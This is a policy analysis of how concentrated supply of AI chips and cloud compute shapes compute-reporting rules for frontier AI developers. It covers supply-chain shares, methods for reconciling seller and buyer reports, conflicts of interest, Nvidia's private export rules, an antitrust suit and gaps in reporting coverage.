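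Compute reports could also help check promises about timing. Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Advance notice of training runs would have put the November plan on record, and a cloud provider could see roughly when a large, steady job began. However, the chips would probably do other work during the delay, so a cloud bill alone could not confirm it. And if the new model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, as most of this year's Claude models did, a reporting duty with the old American threshold would not cover it.

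A developer with few chips and unusually good methods would go unnoticed under any of these compute rules. Its model's loss would reveal its progress sooner than a capability test could, but only if someone already had a reason to ask for the figure.

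## How concentrated supply of frontier compute changes what reports can do

Most leading models still come from companies that own or rent hundreds of thousands of chips, and only a handful of suppliers can provide that many. This concentration makes some problems with reporting easier to solve and others worse.

### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

The supply chain has the fewest companies at its start. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips outside China, using circuit-printing machines that only ASML builds. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the fast memory that goes into those chips. Nvidia now reserves supplies years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera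 Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Smaller chip designers have to compete with Nvidia for memory from the same three companies.

Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers counts as two.

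Ownership is spread a little more widely. The five largest US hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table takes Google's figure from Epoch AI and the other four from longform.social, which repeats them from the same data.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million | Frontier developers using its chips |
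|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | OpenAI |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | Meta |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | OpenAI, Meta |

Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

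HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines. Chip design scores about 4,800. Chip ownership scores only about 1,240 for the five companies in the table, and the remaining owners add little because each is small. By this measure, Nvidia has much more power than any cloud provider to decide who gets chips.

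It is less clear whether ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Since then, other buyers' spending has grown faster. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 2026. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of this, 71% more than a year earlier, while specialised AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses paid $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that the second group's share was slightly higher in the previous quarter, so the shift may have stalled. Google and Amazon also use many chips of their own design, which Nvidia's accounts leave out.

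### Who depends on whom

A few developers use a large part of this compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million, for a total of 6.1 million. Epoch AI is unsure about several of these figures, and DeepMind's could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

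OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft, which is also its largest investor. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google had invested about $3 billion in it by early 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google*. Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, roughly five times the reporting threshold for computing clusters in President Biden's executive order.

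In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, which trains a competing model, Grok. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the price at up to $15 billion a year.

### Few filers, and two sides to every sale

Five companies could file reports covering 71% of the world's AI compute at little cost. Even a small authority could spot odd figures and call the people who wrote each report.

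Reports from sellers would also improve on outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates shipments from company accounts, prices and news reports, because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Most of its estimates have a margin of error spanning a factor of about two. Nvidia and the other designers could replace these estimates with counts from their order books.

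The bigger advantage is that an authority can compare sellers' reports with buyers' reports. A developer hiding a cluster would want to report a low figure, but Nvidia has a strong incentive to count all its sales as revenue, and auditors check its revenue. The seller and the buyer would usually have to collude for both reports to be wrong in the same way.

Seller reports work badly if they name only the company that pays the seller. Three direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, but Libnanews notes that a direct customer may be a server builder that passes the equipment on to several others. Reports have to trace the chips to their final owner, and every intermediary has to report as well.

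Google and Amazon also design chips for themselves. Google's own chips provide nearly 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world total. Because no separate seller supplies these chips, an authority would have to check Google's figures against those of the companies that help make them. Broadcom helps Google produce the chips and reports the revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses Broadcom's disclosures to estimate what Google spent on them. TSMC would know how many it had manufactured. One advantage of the manufacturing bottleneck is that it leaves an outside record even of chips that nobody sells on the open market.

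### When the numbers do not add up

Suppose a chip company reports shipping 80,000, 90,000, 110,000 and 120,000 H100s in the four quarters of a year, 400,000 in all. At the end of the year, owners declare 250,000 of them in working data centres, leaving a gap of 150,000.

Most of the gap probably comes from ordinary delays, because chips spend time with server makers, in transit and in half-finished buildings. If that takes three months, the last quarter's 120,000 chips are not yet running, which leaves 30,000 unexplained. Those 30,000 would be worth about $1.2 billion and, at 40% utilisation, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 98 days.

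But the number of missing chips depends heavily on the assumed installation delay. If installation takes one month, 40,000 chips should still be waiting to be installed and 110,000 are missing. If it takes four months, nearly 157,000 should be waiting and none are missing. CoreWeave, one of the largest specialised AI clouds, reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year, so officials could easily assume the wrong delay.

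Real global totals have the same problem on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after delivery, 16 million of those would have been running by then, and if they take two quarters, 12 million. That 4 million difference is 40 times the size of the cluster that companies would have had to report in 2023. It is also far larger than the number of Nvidia chips smuggled to China in 2024, which was more than 100,000 by one published estimate, so an authority that compared only world totals would never find those chips.

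Rental figures provide another check. In the example, suppose the owners keep 50,000 of the 250,000 chips and rent out 200,000, but their customers report renting 185,000. The missing 15,000 might be idle or rented to customers too small to report, or a developer might have understated its use.

Errors can hide a gap as well as create one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller clouds and then rents it out again. If Microsoft and a smaller cloud both declared the same 20,000 chips, the declared total of 250,000 would include only 230,000 distinct chips, and the unexplained gap would be 50,000 instead of 30,000.

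Officials could avoid much of this by comparing records for individual chips. If every report listed serial numbers and delivery dates, officials could see which 30,000 chips had disappeared and who had last received them. Missing chips are also far easier to notice in one company's records than in national totals. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) puts the value of the servers in the Super Micro smuggling case at about $2.5 billion. That is only 2.3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter, but a gap of that size would be easy to see in the records of the company that bought the servers.

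Records still can't show what a missing chip is doing. It might be in a warehouse in Texas or a data centre in Shenzhen, and someone has to check in person to find out.

### Landlords who are also rivals

Confidentiality is harder to protect when few companies file reports, even if the authority publishes only totals. Suppose it released the combined compute of the five developers, 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Google knows DeepMind's figure, OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, and outsiders can estimate SpaceXAI's compute to within about 14%. By subtracting those three, Google would learn that Anthropic and Meta, which both rent chips from it, had about 2.2 million between them.

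Statistical offices commonly test whether the second-largest company in a total could use the total to work out the largest company's figure. A total for the five developers would pass easily, because the second-largest could not separate the largest's figure from the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that the other three have. But the test assumes that each company knows only its own figure, which is not true when some of them supply the others.

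Conflicts of interest affect the reports. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it and owns part of it. If the law required Google to report suspicious use of its chips, its stake in Anthropic would give it a reason not to report, while its interest in Gemini would give it a reason to report on weak grounds, so that official inquiries would slow a competitor down. A supplier with no stake in its customer also has a conflict, because reporting the customer could lose it revenue. SpaceXAI, for example, would hardly want to lose a customer that may pay $15 billion a year.

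Investment can strengthen the tie between a cloud provider and its AI customers. A January 2025 report by the US Federal Trade Commission, as described by PYMNTS, found that companies such as Google and Microsoft required AI firms to spend some of the money they received on the investor's products or services. A provider that reported such a customer would put both its investment and its sales at risk.

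This problem is less serious for Anthropic because it rents computing from several cloud providers. No single provider sees all of its computing, and the authority can add their figures together. A law could also require a cloud provider to keep its reporting staff separate from its AI laboratory and its investment team, although compliance would be difficult to verify from outside.

The authority may also depend on the companies for expertise. Few people know how a cluster of 300,000 chips works, and most of them are employed by companies that run or supply one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) shows that independent researchers can produce useful estimates, but they often have to infer what chips a developer has from its electricity capacity or spending. An authority without its own experts might ask Nvidia to explain an odd figure in a report about one of Nvidia's own customers.

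### When the supplier makes the rules

A dominant supplier can also impose reporting of its own. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes the limit as a share of revenue instead. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction orally, and the company has never published or confirmed it, so outsiders cannot determine which description is right. The instruction applies only to new contracts.

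Nvidia has more than halved the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, providers in South-East Asia that want to become official Nvidia partners must now use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

A cloud provider has to tell Nvidia something about its customers to show that it meets the 51% rule. This is a private reporting duty, run by a company that also sells chips to the provider's competitors. Nvidia has also offered conditional support of up to $32 billion to specialised companies that rent out compute, so it may be learning about the competitors of firms it backs.

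After the US remote-access rule took effect on November 19, sellers became stricter still. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites reports that chip sellers would no longer supply specialised clouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia also told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia for the time being. The US rule generally allowed a data centre with 5,000 H100s to rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, but the sellers' policy would stop that data centre from buying any more chips.

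Sellers' caution is understandable, since a sale can now be illegal if the seller does not know who a data centre's customers are. But it gives the government a stricter policy than the one it wrote, and the government does not have to defend it. A small cloud provider in Singapore cannot comment on a draft of a seller's decision, demand reasons for it or challenge it in court, as it could with a public rule. One such provider told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

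Private rules may work better than public ones in some ways. Nvidia knows its buyers well and can stop a shipment in a day, while a government would need months to write a comparable rule. But Nvidia can change or drop its policy just as quickly, and it has an interest in selling more chips. In October, a report linked 32 restricted B300 chips to the state-owned operator China Telecom after somebody left a monitoring tool exposed on the internet. Neither Nvidia's list of authorised buyers nor US export law had kept those chips out.

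### The lawsuit over slowing down

When so few companies lead an industry, their chief executives can appear to reach an agreement in public within a day. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together and be more careful about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day.

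Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of all paying US subscribers. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less. Amodei had anticipated this legal problem in his essay and suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for conversations about safety.

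The plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that several people endorsed the same essay. They also argue that coordination began months earlier, citing a July statement by senior staff about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

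Compute reports fit fairly well within the distinction the plaintiffs draw, as long as a law requires them and each company files only with the authority. A problem arises if companies want to use the reports to check one another's promises. The authority could restrict what they learn by confirming only that every company had stayed below an agreed limit, without releasing figures. But if the companies had chosen the limit, the authority would be helping them enforce the kind of agreement the plaintiffs call illegal. A limit set by Congress or a regulator would not raise that problem.

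### What the reports would miss

A reporting duty on the five American hyperscalers would leave out 29% of the world's AI compute, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies own a little over 1 million of those. SpaceXAI, CoreWeave, smaller clouds, governments and ordinary businesses have most of the rest, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of ownership. A duty based on cluster size would cover the largest clusters outside the hyperscalers, but not a developer that combined several smaller ones.

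China is making more of its own chips, which American sellers could not report. Tom's Hardware expects Huawei to produce 1.6 million in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million between them, and Cambricon 300,000. Chinese demand exceeds 5 million. Most of the Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so the production figures overstate China's capacity. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. Nvidia can legally export these cards because they fall below the limits for advanced chips, so a report that covered only advanced chips would leave them out.

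Ownership figures for China exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent has reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in South-East Asia. If they are as fast as Nvidia's B200, they are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, or more than a fifth of everything Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, has discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from smaller clouds in Europe. At the B200's rating, 8,000 of them would total 288 million TPP, which is 24 times the threshold in the US remote-access rule but less than a fifth of the 2023 threshold for reporting a cluster. New customers are most likely to find spare capacity at smaller clouds, which also have the fewest lawyers to advise them on what to report.

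Compute reports also would not cover people who download a model's weights instead of training their own model. They get the benefit of a large training run and can strip out the safeguards. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind closed models in quality, and by the end of the year the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months. An authority might learn about the original training run if the developer was within its jurisdiction, but not about the thousands of downloaded copies.

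Hugging Face would know most about those copies, since its website is the main place where developers share such models. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists an agreement by Nvidia to buy the company. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, will also own the best record of which open models people download.

### Reporting power and reducing it

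An ordoliberal would welcome this information but find it insufficient, because reports would show officials the private power that worried Eucken without reducing it. Even if every company filed a perfect report tomorrow, Google would still own a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia could still easily ruin a small cloud provider.

Complying with reporting duties may even increase the concentration of supply, because large providers can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Nvidia's shorter list of authorised buyers has the same effect, since it leaves fewer companies with chips to rent out. An authority that wants few companies filing reports would have little reason to object.

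Concentrated supply is a reason to pair reports with competition measures, and two European inquiries could lead to some. In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large technology platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that neither service met the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission relied instead on their size, the cost of switching, and evidence that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud. Amazon replied that competition in Europe was healthy, and Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growth.

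Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in late November that the Commission would confirm the designation within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The two companies would then have six months to comply with limits on favouring their own services and with duties to let customers move their data and combine services from different clouds. The Act also forbids gatekeepers from competing with business customers by using private data those customers generate. This rule would apply to what a cloud provider learns about a developer's computing, so it directly addresses the provider's conflict of interest.

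The United Kingdom has taken a softer approach. In 2025, an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British cloud market and that customers very rarely switched. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies a legal status that would let it impose rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA instead accepted voluntary promises to make moving data cheaper and different clouds easier to combine, and planned to review progress after six months (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, which was expected to last nine months from May, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

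Both inquiries are mainly concerned with ordinary businesses that have built their systems on one cloud and cannot afford to leave, and neither was designed with frontier developers in mind. Anthropic rents from at least four suppliers, so it seems much less trapped, although moving between Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips means rewriting software. The inquiries also do not address Nvidia, even though chip design is more concentrated than cloud services. A competition measure aimed at frontier compute would have to cover how Nvidia allocates scarce chips, whether it may set conditions on its customers' customers, and what investors demand in return for their money.

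People who want to monitor AI development may accept a concentrated industry, despite its drawbacks, because officials can watch it more easily. The five hyperscalers own about 14.2 million H100-equivalents. If the same compute were split evenly among 142 companies, each would own about 100,000, just below the 2023 cluster threshold, and none would have to report. A developer could also split a training run among more providers, and the authority would have to match far more sellers and buyers.

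The example is extreme, and lawmakers could lower the threshold as the number of owners grew. More importantly, counting chips requires concentration at only one stage. As long as TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, regulators can learn from its records how many exist and who designed them, whether five companies or 500 buy them. Competition among chip designers and clouds would therefore make it harder to track where chips are and who uses them, but not to count them. Many of the most useful competition measures also would not disperse the hardware. For example, Amazon could keep its campus in Indiana under a rule that stopped it from using what it learns there about Anthropic.
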